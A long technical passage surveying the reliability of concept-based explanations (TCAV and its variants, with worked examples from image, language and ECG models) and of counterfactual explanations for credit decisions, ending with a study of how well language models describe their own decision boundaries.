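| Input | Sensitivity, first CAV | Sensitivity, second CAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.089 | −0.076 |
| 4 | −0.447 | −0.780 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

Input 4's sensitivity changed twice as much as input 3's, but only input 3's crossed zero, and that crossing alone lowered the score by 0.25.

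With more random pictures, successive CAVs would lie closer together, and input 3 would eventually keep its sign. An input whose true sensitivity is zero never does. Its measured sensitivity gets smaller as the CAV improves, but it is still positive about half the time. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs at or near zero sensitivity borderline points. (The border here is zero sensitivity, and these inputs may be far from the model's decision boundary.)

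One borderline point in a class of 200 can change the score by only 0.005. Many borderline points with similar gradients can change it much more, because the same error in the CAV can flip them all together. If 40 of the 200 flip together, with either sign equally likely, the score jumps by 0.2 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If they flipped independently, the standard deviation would be about 0.016.

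In most of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the variance of the CAV fell. The score's spread differs greatly between models. According to the fitted curves, the score from a single run with 300 random examples has a standard deviation of about 0.04 for textures in a ResNet50 layer and 0.15 for types of adjective in a layer of BERT, a language model. For the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income, it is 0.32 with an SVM. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so an analyst can learn very little from a single such run on that network. Small networks may give many inputs the same gradient, which would explain the result. The difference of means had a much lower standard deviation at the same layer, about 0.08.

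### Replacing the sign count

Schnoor and colleagues blame the way each input's contribution to the score jumps from 0 to 1 when its sensitivity passes zero. Their α-TCAV uses a smooth function instead:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\big)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $t$. An input with a sensitivity of zero now contributes 0.5, and one with a large positive sensitivity contributes nearly 1. A very large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

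With $\alpha = 1$, the four inputs contribute 0.81, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.33 under the first CAV, an average of 0.57. Under the second CAV they contribute 0.84, 0.65, 0.47 and 0.22, an average of 0.54. The difference is far smaller than the drop from 0.75 to 0.50, but this comparison overstates the method's stability because an $\alpha$ of 1 pulls every contribution towards 0.5. A small enough $\alpha$ would make any two scores nearly equal.

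To avoid an arbitrary choice, Schnoor and colleagues calibrate each input separately. An input with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\kappa S/\tau)$ to the score, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of its sensitivity over repeated draws of the CAV. If $\kappa = 1$, this contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one and no prior opinion about it. Suppose each entry of the CAV in the example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. For input 3, $\tau$ is then about 0.13, and its first sensitivity of 0.089 contributes 0.76. The calibrated scores for the two CAVs are 0.69 and 0.57, and the difference between them is about half the difference between the ordinary scores.

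An analyst who uses the difference of means can estimate $\tau$ by taking the dot product of the input's gradient with each example's activation, computing the variance of these products within each set, and dividing each variance by the size of its set. The square root of the sum of the two results is the estimate of $\tau$.

Even with calibration, a neutral input's contribution doesn't converge as the analyst adds examples, because $S/\tau$ has the same distribution however many are used when the true sensitivity is zero. With $\kappa = 1$, the contribution is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 instead of the sign count's 1/4. Only a fixed $\alpha$ removes the variance as $N$ grows, but the contribution can then no longer be interpreted as a probability.

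### One large run or several small ones?

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several modest runs and averaging the results to get a stable score, because the variance of an average of $s$ independent runs is $1/s$ of the variance of one. In their test, splitting 2,000 random images among more runs lowered the variance of the average. They recommend a single large run for analysts who need the vector itself, such as those correcting a bias in the network.

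Schnoor and colleagues object that each small run produces a noisier CAV, which moves the expected score towards 0.5. They would estimate one CAV from all the data and smooth the score. Their formulas allow a comparison for a single input. Suppose the input's true sensitivity is positive and equals one standard deviation of the estimate from all the data. Without noise, the input would contribute 1 to the sign count.

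| Method | Average contribution | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign count, one CAV from all the data | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Average of five sign counts | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Averaging five runs makes the result more stable but also makes the concept look more neutral than it is. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, where $s$ is the number of runs (so $\kappa = 1/2$ for five), reproduces the average of the runs. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance with this setting is never larger than that of the average, even for a whole class. The proof assumes that errors in the CAV are normally distributed with a known covariance, which the analyst has to estimate in practice.

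They also tested the methods on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redraws of the CAV in each setting. The α-TCAV score with the matched $\kappa$ varied least and the single sign count varied most. The variance of every method, including the sign count, fell as the number of examples rose from 40 to 400. This differs from the plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau found, perhaps because few of the bird photographs had sensitivities near zero. Smoothing left the ranking of the concepts almost unchanged, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most has little reason to prefer it.

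The two groups discuss slightly different procedures. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the random examples and reuse every concept example in each run, whereas Schnoor and colleagues split both sets. Dividing 50 concept pictures among five runs leaves only ten for each, a serious loss. Dividing a large pool of random pictures does much less harm, and an analyst with enough computing time may not need to divide it at all. On the evidence of both papers, the worst option is a score computed by counting signs in a single run.

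### The score depends on the layer

Even a stable score describes the network's response at only one layer. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested a small network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second sections of day-long recordings. One concept was uneven spacing between heartbeats. A shift towards uneven spacing tended to raise the network's score for fibrillation at an early layer but lower it at the middle and final layers. The results at all three layers were statistically significant, so an analyst who tested only one layer could have reported either conclusion, depending on the layer.

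Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, define what agreement between layers would require. If $f$ takes activations from an earlier layer to a later one, the CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent when, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

Most networks can't satisfy this condition because their layers are not linear. Suppose $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $v_1$ is 1. Adding $v_1$ to an activation of 2 gives 3, which raises the later activation by 1. Adding $v_1$ to an activation of −3 gives −2, which leaves the later activation at 0. The condition would therefore require $v_2$ to be both 1 and 0.

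Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend building CAVs at several layers. If the effect is positive at some layers and negative at others, a firm has no basis for saying without qualification that its model treats uneven spacing as evidence of fibrillation, and it should report the score for each layer it tested.

### The score can depend on position

In an image network, the activation usually contains separate numbers for each region of the picture. If every concept example has stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Suppose one number records stripes on the left and another records stripes on the right, so that the CAV is (1, 0). A network that responds only to stripes on the right has a gradient of (0, 1), so the sensitivity is zero and the analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes have no effect.

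To check whether a CAV depends on where the concept appears in an image, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of the CAV that corresponds to each region and map the results. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis, shows that these maps reflect whether the concept appeared at the edges or in the middle of the example images. Adding mirror images of the examples is a simple way to reduce dependence on left-right position.

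An analyst may also want to study position itself. Nicolson and colleagues can test whether a network treats stripes on the left and right the same way by building a separate CAV for each position. For a chest X-ray network, such a test could show whether a nodule affects the prediction equally in each lung.

### One vector can represent several concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also separates examples of another concept. For a CAV $v_1$ and a second concept, every activation $a_2^+$ with that concept has to score higher along $v_1$ than every activation $a_2^-$ without it:

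$$a_2^+ \cdot v_1 > a_2^- \cdot v_1$$

A single exception violates the definition. The classifiers behind CAVs typically reach only 80% to 95% accuracy even on their own concepts, so in practice concepts are entangled to varying degrees. An analyst can measure the degree of entanglement with the cosine similarity between CAVs.

Nicolson and colleagues generated Elements, a set of artificial pictures, to study entanglement where the correct answer is known. They control the colour, shape, texture and position of each object, and they made three versions of the set, each with a stronger association between red and triangles than the last. Suppose the CAV for red is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents redness and the second triangles. If a class depends only on triangles, its gradient is (0, 1), and every input has a sensitivity of 0.6 to "red". The TCAV score for red is therefore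 1.0, although colour has no effect on the class.

The remedy depends on where the association comes from. If the analyst chose mostly red triangles as examples of red, better examples will fix the problem. If the network's training pictures rarely separated red from triangles, the network itself may represent the two together. New examples may then fail to separate them, in which case the analyst can only report that the score applies to the combination.

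Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking whether the CAVs of related concepts relate to each other as an expert would expect. They applied their checks to an earlier use of CAVs to diagnose melanoma and found that entanglement made the explanations impossible to interpret.

This problem is particularly direct in the heart study. Heartbeats are less evenly spaced during fibrillation, so a CAV for uneven spacing may mostly represent fibrillation itself. Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every CAV from recordings without fibrillation. Six of the nine combinations of concept and layer gave the same result as before. For uneven spacing at the final layer, the effect changed from negative to positive. One other result lost significance, and another became significant. They don't claim to know which version is right in those three cases. The new CAVs avoid the direct confusion with the diagnosis, but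 they come from a different population.

### The choice of examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), as cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, compared several sets of example images for the same concept and found that the resulting CAVs could point in very different directions. In the melanoma case, Nicolson and colleagues found that what a CAV meant could also change substantially depending on whether the negative examples were random images or images labelled as lacking the concept.

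The bird experiment shows how such a difference can arise. Schnoor and colleagues built a reference CAV by comparing all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so this vector partly describes the species. For a second reference, they compared birds within each species and averaged the differences. The share of inputs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. For some of the smoothed scores, the error measured against the second reference grew slightly with more data, because random error fell and the systematic difference became easier to see.

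An analyst can test for this by building the CAV again from an independent set of examples and reporting both scores, along with the angle between the two vectors. Nicolson's thesis proposes a method, TextCAVs, that needs no labelled examples. It passes a written description of the concept through CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, then uses a linear transformation to map the output into the activation space of the network under study. The analyst doesn't have to choose pictures, but the result depends on the wording, CLIP and the transformation.

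Published work often omits such checks. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed applications of CAVs in medical imaging and on standard image datasets, and listed six papers that could have benefited from checking several layers, nine from checking entanglement and eight from checking position.

### Encoded or used?

A TCAV score can make a network appear to use a concept that it merely encodes. Suppose a chest X-ray network's activations differ clearly between two makes of scanner, but its diagnoses all have sensitivities to that difference close to zero. TCAV would still compute a score from the signs of those sensitivities, and the score could be near 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on which examples were used to train the CAV. An analyst should therefore check the size of the sensitivities as well as the score.

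A stronger test is to take a full step along the CAV and run the rest of the network again, as in the conceptual counterfactuals described earlier. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) also measures a concept's effect on predictions this way. The test doesn't solve entanglement, however. If the vector for red is (0.8, 0.6), moving along it also adds triangles, and the analyst can't tell whether the red or the triangles changed the prediction.

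Generated pictures allow a cleaner test, because an analyst can change an object's colour and keep its shape. Nicolson and colleagues designed Elements partly for this reason. They define the classes, so they know which concepts a network needs to classify the pictures correctly. An assessor of a medical device rarely has such pictures, and evidence that the network uses a particular sign to make a diagnosis will usually be weaker than evidence that it encodes the sign.

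### Concepts that no single direction fits

A common objection to CAVs is that a concept may not correspond to one direction. Suppose a layer's activation is a single number, which is near 0 for normal skin, −2 for unusually pale patches and +2 for unusually dark ones. Examples of the concept "unusual colour" lie on both sides of the normal pictures, so no linear classifier can separate the two sets. If pale and dark examples are equally common, the difference of means is also zero. The analyst might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't encode the concept.

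Wenkmann and Garreau describe two extensions that drop the requirement of linear separation. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use a non-linear SVM to find a region of activation space that represents a concept. In the example, the region could cover both ends of the scale. Concept gradients (Bai et al., 2023) represent the concept with a non-linear function, whose gradient can point in different directions for different inputs. If the function is the square of the activation, its gradient points towards darker skin at +2 and towards paler skin at −2, so it correctly points towards "more unusual" in both places.

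Concept activation regions also did well in the stability experiments. For the ResNet50 textures at one layer, the fitted variance of the score fell towards zero with no visible plateau. The regions take longer to compute than ordinary CAVs because their computation time grows with the square of the number of random examples, rather than in proportion to it.

A sufficiently flexible classifier is harder to interpret because it may recognise a concept by combining numbers in a way that the rest of the network never does. This widens the gap between what the network encodes and what it uses. A curved boundary also does not correct a biased set of examples or separate red from triangles. A sensible first step is to compare linear and non-linear classifiers on new pictures. If the linear one is about as accurate, the objection matters little in practice for that concept and layer. If it does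 much worse, a single vector is a poor description of the concept.

### What a significant result leaves open

The t-test described earlier accounts only for variation from the random pictures. Every run uses the same concept examples, network, layer and type of classifier, so the test can't show whether the result depends on any of them.

Jennah and colleagues show how much can depend on the network alone. They trained their heart-rhythm model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. For each model they compared the scores of 200 CAVs with those of 200 random ones, using CAVs built without fibrillation recordings and correcting for the nine comparisons. The table gives the number of models with each result:

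| Concept | Layer | Significant, positive | Significant, negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven spacing | early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven spacing | middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Uneven spacing | final | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Abnormal beats | early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Abnormal beats | middle | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Abnormal beats | final | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from rhythm change | early | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Distance from rhythm change | middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
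| Distance from rhythm change | final | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In four of the nine rows, some models gave a significant positive result and others a significant negative one. Jennah and colleagues count three rows as successful replications, but only two meet their own rule, which requires a significant result in all five models. The study covers one small network and one dataset of 84 recordings, so it can't show how common such reversals are elsewhere.

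A reversal doesn't prove that the explanation of the original model was wrong. Networks that start from different weights may reach similar accuracy in different ways, and each score could be accurate for its own network. Because the study used logistic regression, the reversal could also come from differences between networks in the tilt of the classifier's CAV. Repeating the study with the difference of means would help to separate these possibilities. Either way, a manufacturer that retrains its model has to run the concept tests again, because a significant score for the old version may have the opposite sign in the new one.

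## How many counterfactuals fit one decision, and do they stay valid?

A decision rarely has only one counterfactual. In the loan example, the refused applicant would get her loan with an income of £45,000, or with £35,000 and no missed payment. With 14 features, there are 16,383 combinations of features to change, and many of them may lead to approval, so the bank has to choose which counterfactual to report. Running the model confirms a counterfactual's validity only for the current version. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant reapplies, the changes it reported may no longer get her the loan.

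### Ten methods, one person

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) describe a 26-year-old widow whose income a model predicted to be below $50,000. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms to find changes that would reverse the prediction. One found none, and the other nine changed 13 of the 14 features between them. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. SEDC produced a 39-year-old man with a master's degree whose record listed him as both never married and a wife.

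The full study covered 40 datasets, with a random forest (a kind of tree ensemble) and a neural network for each, and 200 cases per model. Brughmans and colleagues counted how many features a person could keep out of the explanation, or bring into it, just by choosing among the ten algorithms. On average, at least one algorithm left a given feature unchanged 99.6% of the time, and at least one changed it 62% of the time for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks. A lender could therefore nearly always keep gender out of an explanation, and could blame a particular feature about three times in five.

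The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because an explanation that changes one feature out of 14 leaves out the other 13. The sparsest algorithm in the study left out about 85% of the features by itself. Adding the other nine algorithms raised that to almost 100%, so there was hardly ever a feature that every algorithm had to change. The second figure varied widely, from about 20% on a chess dataset to 100% on several others. Neither the number of features nor the model's accuracy explained the variation, and the type of model made little difference. The type of algorithm did matter, since the six that aim for realistic results together changed 58% or 59% of the features, while the four that aim only for small changes together changed 36% or 37%.

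Hinns and colleagues likewise observe that methods disagree most when they optimise different measures of quality. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten algorithms gave widely varying results for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Even with one algorithm, settings and random seeds can change the result. To reproduce a counterfactual, an examiner therefore needs the model, method, settings, seeds and the rule for ranking the results.

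### What a set of alternatives solves

One response is to give the applicant several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, in the hope that she can act on at least one. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a diverse range may be more helpful than only the closest one. Brughmans and colleagues think variety is most useful when everyone involved wants the same outcome, as a doctor and patient usually do.

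Even when a lender gives a refused applicant several counterfactuals, the lender chooses which ones to include, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. It can leave gender out of four counterfactuals as easily as out of one.

Giving an applicant several counterfactuals also does little to protect her against advice that stops being valid. They all depend on the same model, so if the bank becomes stricter, they may all fail together. If each of three counterfactuals has an 80% chance of staying valid until she reapplies, the chance that at least one does is 99% if they fail independently, but lower if they tend to fail together. She will probably also have followed only one of them, so it won't help her if a different one is still valid.

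How long a counterfactual's advice stays valid depends on what changes. Kinjo, following an earlier survey, distinguishes robustness to small differences in the input, to imperfect execution of the advice, to changes in the model, and to the choice among equally accurate models.

### Similar applicants, different advice

Two people with nearly the same data and the same decision should get similar counterfactuals. The nearest counterfactual can violate this even for a linear model. Suppose the bank uses the earlier loan score, a MAD of 8 for income (in thousands) and a MAD of 1 for missed payments. Two applicants have each missed one payment, and their incomes differ by £200:

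| Income | Distance to an income of £45,000 | Distance to no missed payment | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| £36,900 | 1.01 | 1.00 | no missed payment |
| £37,100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | income of £45,000 |

The bank tells the first applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, and the second that she needed to earn £7,900 more. Both statements are true, and each gives the nearest counterfactual for that applicant. But if the applicants compared letters, they could reasonably find the treatment arbitrary, and a small error in someone's recorded income could change which explanation they receive.

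The jump affects only applicants for whom two counterfactuals are almost equally far away, so its frequency depends on how many such applicants there are. In this example, the bank can remove the jump by reporting the smallest change for each combination of features, which Ustun and colleagues' solver can find for linear models. Both applicants would then see both options, with income figures that differ by £200. A random search for diverse counterfactuals does not guarantee this, because it may find different options for each applicant.

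### Advice that someone follows imperfectly

In Kinjo's example of imperfect execution, an applicant needs to earn £5,000 more but manages only £4,800. If the counterfactual lies exactly on the decision boundary, she gets another refusal. When people are as likely to fall slightly short of such a target as to exceed it, half will fail.

The obvious remedy is to require the score to exceed the threshold by a margin. For a linear model, the analyst calculates the margin by multiplying each feature's largest likely error by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. In the loan example, an income error of £1,000 requires a margin of 0.1, which raises the target from £45,000 to £46,000. If the bank also wants the advice to stay valid after one more missed payment, the margin becomes 1.1 and the target £56,000. Guarding against more errors and changes raises the target further and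 may make the advice impossible to follow.

With a neural network, the analyst can estimate how often the counterfactual fails by running the model on many slightly altered copies of it. Proving that it never fails within the allowed errors requires a verifier, which is subject to the limits on network size described earlier.

### After the bank retrains its model

An applicant may need a year or two to raise her income, and by then the bank may have retrained its model on new data. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) cite several methods for finding counterfactuals that remain valid after retraining in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, including interval abstraction, which they developed in earlier work. The analyst replaces each weight in the model with a range that should contain its value after retraining, then accepts a counterfactual only if it leads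 to approval under every combination of weights in those ranges.

Suppose the loan model's weight on income could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11, the penalty per missed payment from 0.9 to 1.1, and the constant from −3.6 to −3.4. With one missed payment, the least favourable model gives an income of 45 a score of

$$0.09 \times 45 - 1.1 - 3.6 = -0.65$$

The advice to earn £45,000 therefore fails the test. The score under this least favourable model reaches zero at an income of about 52.2.

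Other methods settle for a probabilistic guarantee. In the same example, suppose the three numbers vary independently according to bell curves centred on their present values, with the ranges above extending two standard deviations either way. The applicant's target then depends on how much certainty the bank wants:

| Requirement | Income needed | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| The current model approves | £45,000 | £15,000 |
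| 95% of retrained models approve | £49,200 | £19,200 |
| Every model in the ranges approves | £52,200 | £22,200 |

At £45,000, half of the retrained models would refuse her. Another £4,200 would raise the share that approve her from 50% to 95%, and a further £3,000 would guarantee approval.

For a network, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, but the bank can estimate them by retraining. If it fixes the counterfactual first, then trains 59 new models on fresh samples of data and all 59 approve, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of models trained this way would approve. Interval abstraction avoids the repeated training but is usually too conservative for networks, because its bounds widen from layer to layer, like those of the simple verifier described earlier. The test may therefore reject a counterfactual that would survive.

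Neither guarantee covers changes larger than the analyst assumed. After a recession, the bank might want to lend less, and its new model's weights could fall far outside the assumed ranges. The bank could avoid the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it might then have to make some loans that its new model would refuse.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Model multiplicity means that several equally accurate models disagree on individual cases. A bank could have deployed any of them, and its advice to an applicant depends on which it chose. Kinjo gives the example of an applicant who needs £5,000 more under one model and £15,000 more under another.

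Jiang and colleagues trained 150 small neural networks on each of three datasets, covering loan approval, reoffending and credit risk. The networks differed in random seed, data split and layer size. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 networks and decided cases by majority vote within each set. For each case, they computed one counterfactual per network, using a method that guarantees the counterfactual is valid for that network.

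They then tested the counterfactual from each network in the majority on all the other networks in the majority. The counterfactuals were almost never all valid for every network. This is a severe test, because a single failure is enough to fail the case. If all ten networks agree on a decision, there are 90 pairings of a counterfactual with another network. Even if each pairing had an independent 95% chance of success, all 90 would succeed only about 1% of the time.

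A stricter policy keeps only counterfactuals that are valid for every network in the majority. These give an applicant more information about her prospects, but in up to 70% of cases there were none to report. A wider search might have found one in some of these cases, since each network contributed only one candidate.

Jiang and colleagues propose using computational argumentation, a set of formal methods for reasoning with conflicting information. They treat each model and each counterfactual as an argument. A model and its own counterfactual support each other. Two models conflict if they give different decisions on the case, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that doesn't change its decision. An algorithm searches for the largest group of arguments that contains no conflicts and can counter every attack from arguments outside it.

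Suppose three models refuse an applicant a loan and two approve it. If each refusing model's counterfactual fails on the other two refusing models, no two of those three can belong to the same group. If each approving model's counterfactual also works on the other approving model, those two form the largest group. The applicant then gets the loan even though most models refused it, so the need for a consistent explanation has changed the decision.

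In the tests, the version of the method with the strongest guarantees always returned at least one model with a valid counterfactual. On the loan and reoffending data, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of majority voting. Accuracy fell most on the credit data with 30 models, from 70.9% to 68.2%. The guarantee covers only models in the winning group, so a counterfactual may still fail under a model outside it.

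Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, let the bank choose how much weight to give the least favourable models. Let $\ell$ be one minus the approval probability that a model $M$ gives the counterfactual $x'$. Their measure of risk is

$$\rho_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_M\big[e^{\theta\, \ell(M(x'))}\big]$$

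When $\theta$ is near zero, the risk is close to the average of $\ell$ over the models. As $\theta$ grows, the risk approaches the largest value of $\ell$, which comes from the model that gives approval the lowest probability. Suppose nine models give an applicant's counterfactual a 0.9 probability of approval and the tenth gives it 0.3. The risk is 0.16 for $\theta$ near zero, 0.18 for $\theta = 1$, 0.47 for $\theta = 10$ and 0.68 for $\theta = 100$. If the bank requires a risk below 0.4, the counterfactual passes at $\theta = 1$ but fails at $\theta = 10$, where the search has to move further from the applicant's present situation. Because $\theta$ doesn't translate directly into a number of models, the bank should also count how many models approve the result.

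### What robustness costs

Kinjo's evolutionary search treats each model's prediction as a separate objective. It keeps a candidate unless another one is at least as good for every model and better for at least one. A search on a weighted average of the predictions would return a single compromise, in which a gain under one model could offset a large loss under another.

Kinjo tested the search on simulated data, where the formula that produced the outcomes is known, and asked whether each counterfactual would really have improved the outcome. The target was the highest possible prediction, not a change of decision. The records had five features, each between −10 and 10, and the counterfactual was supposed to stay within a distance of 3. The table compares searches on a single model with a joint search on the three most accurate models:

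| Search | First simulation: distance | First simulation: real improvement | Second simulation: distance | Second simulation: real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.43 | 70.5% | 8.87 | 65.5% |
| LightGBM (another tree ensemble) | 2.19 | 76.5% | 11.20 | 71.0% |
| Linear regression | 3.01 | 100% | 3.00 | 55.0% |
| Neural network | 3.00 | 100% | 3.02 | 100% |
| Three models jointly | 2.90 | 100% | 2.78 | 96.0% |

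In the first simulation, nearly a quarter of the counterfactuals from LightGBM raised the prediction without improving the outcome. The joint search eliminated these failures, but its counterfactuals required changes about a third larger and were slightly further from the training data. It was no more reliable than the neural network alone, and in the second simulation it was slightly less reliable.

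The figures are averages over only 20 starting cases and aren't very stable. Kinjo's tables give success rates of 80%, 96% and 97.5% for what appears to be the same setting in the second simulation. The joint search still has a practical advantage, because with real data the bank wouldn't know which single model to trust. But models trained on the same records can share a mistake, so a change that succeeds under all of them may still not help the applicant.

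Choosing counterfactuals close to real data may help against multiplicity. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that counterfactuals near the training data are more likely to hold across models than those closest to the original input. But the nearest realistic counterfactual may be much further from the input than the nearest counterfactual of any kind.

### Changing a feature and acting in the world

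A counterfactual describes different numbers on a form, but the applicant has to decide what to do, and one action may change several numbers. Suppose a lender uses this model, with income and savings in thousands of pounds:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{income} + 0.1 \times \text{savings} - 5$$

An applicant earns 30 and has saved 5, so her score is −1.5. If her income rises, she will probably save more as well. A causal graph represents these relationships with arrows from causes to effects:

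$$\text{income} \to \text{savings}, \qquad \text{income} \to \text{score}, \qquad \text{savings} \to \text{score}$$

A search that changes only her income holds her savings at £5,000 and gives a target income of £45,000. But suppose each extra pound of income adds 50p to her savings by the time she reapplies. At an income of £40,000 she will have £10,000 in savings, and her score will already be zero. The bank's advice would have her earn £5,000 more than she needs.

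The usual distance measures don't reflect the difference. If the analyst adds up the changes, an income of 45 with savings of 5 and an income of 40 with savings of 10 are both 15 units away. But in the second case the applicant only has to raise income by 10 units, because the 5 extra units of savings follow from that.

Amir-Hossein Karimi, one of the researchers behind the exact search for networks described earlier, and his colleagues argue that recourse should consist of interventions for this reason. An intervention sets one variable from outside and lets everything that depends on it respond. With $x(a)$ for the applicant's features after action $a$ and its effects, the task is

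$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(x(a)\big) = \text{approve}$$

A change in one feature affects others only in the direction of the arrows. If the applicant puts an inheritance of £15,000 into savings, her score reaches zero but her income stays the same, because no arrow leads from savings to income. Side effects can also work against her. If the model rewarded years with the same employer, she might move to a better-paid job and be refused again because her length of service had dropped to zero.

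The result depends on how accurate the causal model is. If the applicant saves 20p of each extra pound instead of 50p, an income of £40,000 leaves her with savings of £7,000 and a score of −0.3, and the bank refuses her again. In this case the simpler advice to earn £45,000 would have been safer. A bank that uses a causal model should therefore report the whole target, an income of £40,000 and savings of £10,000, so the applicant can see whether she has reached it.

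Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, trace the difference to two accounts of what a counterfactual means. Work on explanations has mostly used the closest possible world in which the outcome differs, while work on fairness has mostly used causal models. Both require someone to decide which facts stay fixed. That decision is fairly clear when the counterfactual changes a person's savings but much harder when it changes their race, because race may have affected where they live and what they earn. An analyst who holds those facts fixed may miss much of the effect of race.

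Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the gap between features and actions affects the whole approach. Their criticism covers both counterfactuals and the lists of principal reasons that US lenders have long given to refused applicants. Such explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. They also assume, like distances based on the MAD, that the training data can put different features on a common scale, and that the features matter only for this decision. But someone who works longer hours to qualify for a loan may harm their health or family life, which no distance measure takes into account. Finally, they assume that the model is stable over time, that increasing a favorable feature never hurts the applicant, and that the outcome is a plain yes or no, although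 a lender may approve the loan at a higher interest rate.

The remedies also raise problems. To find out what an applicant can realistically change, the bank would have to ask about her life and then judge which options suit her, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of respecting her autonomy. More detailed advice also reveals more of the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that the bank has unchecked power over what applicants learn as long as it makes these choices alone.

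### Counterfactuals without data around them

FACE avoids counterfactuals in regions with little data, where models tend to be less reliable, but most other search methods can still produce them. Thibault Laugel and colleagues propose testing whether a path can run from the counterfactual to a correctly classified training case without crossing the decision boundary. If there is no such path, the counterfactual is unsupported, meaning it lies in an isolated region of approvals that contains no correctly approved training case.

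In Kinjo's second simulation, searches on tree ensembles often exceeded the distance limit of 3, in some cases moving more than 40 units, although every feature in the data lay between −10 and 10. The average squared distance from a counterfactual to its nearest training record was about 1,480 for LightGBM, compared with 8.3 for the neural network. Kinjo attributes this to the instability of gradient-based search on tree models. A tree ensemble's prediction is also constant beyond its last threshold, so a nonsensical point far outside the data can receive the same prediction as a realistic one.

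A counterfactual's distance to the nearest record can warn of a problem, but it can't replace Laugel's test. The richest applicant in a bank's files may have no close neighbours, yet nobody would doubt her approval. A counterfactual may also be close to a real approved case even though the model would refuse some applicants who fall between the two.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

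A large language model can classify a case from a written description, and a user can then ask it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such self-generated counterfactuals are correct. The researchers wrote short descriptions of people or houses from two to four features and asked seven models to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of the feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations. The researchers collected each model's answer to every combination, so they could map its decision boundary completely and find the true nearest counterfactual.

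They asked the model for a change that would reverse its prediction and, in a separate kind of request, for the smallest such change, telling it how they would measure size. They then gave the altered description to the same model in a new conversation, so its earlier answer couldn't influence the result.

When the prompt asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the counterfactuals were nearly always valid but much too large. On the income data, 97% reversed the prediction. OpenAI's o3 had perfect validity on all three datasets, but on the heart data its changes overshot the nearest counterfactual by half the span of the data on average. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest possible house, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such a counterfactual is valid but gives almost no information about where the model's decision boundary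 lies.

When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly changed too little. Average validity on the income data fell to 36%. The share of answers that matched a true nearest counterfactual rose from 3% to 15% across all models and datasets, but no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the pattern. It persisted with other distance measures, twenty rewordings of each request and a more random setting of the model. An unstable decision boundary did not explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where 91% of the model's invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Neither greater general ability nor extra reasoning clearly helped among the seven models tested, though these date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

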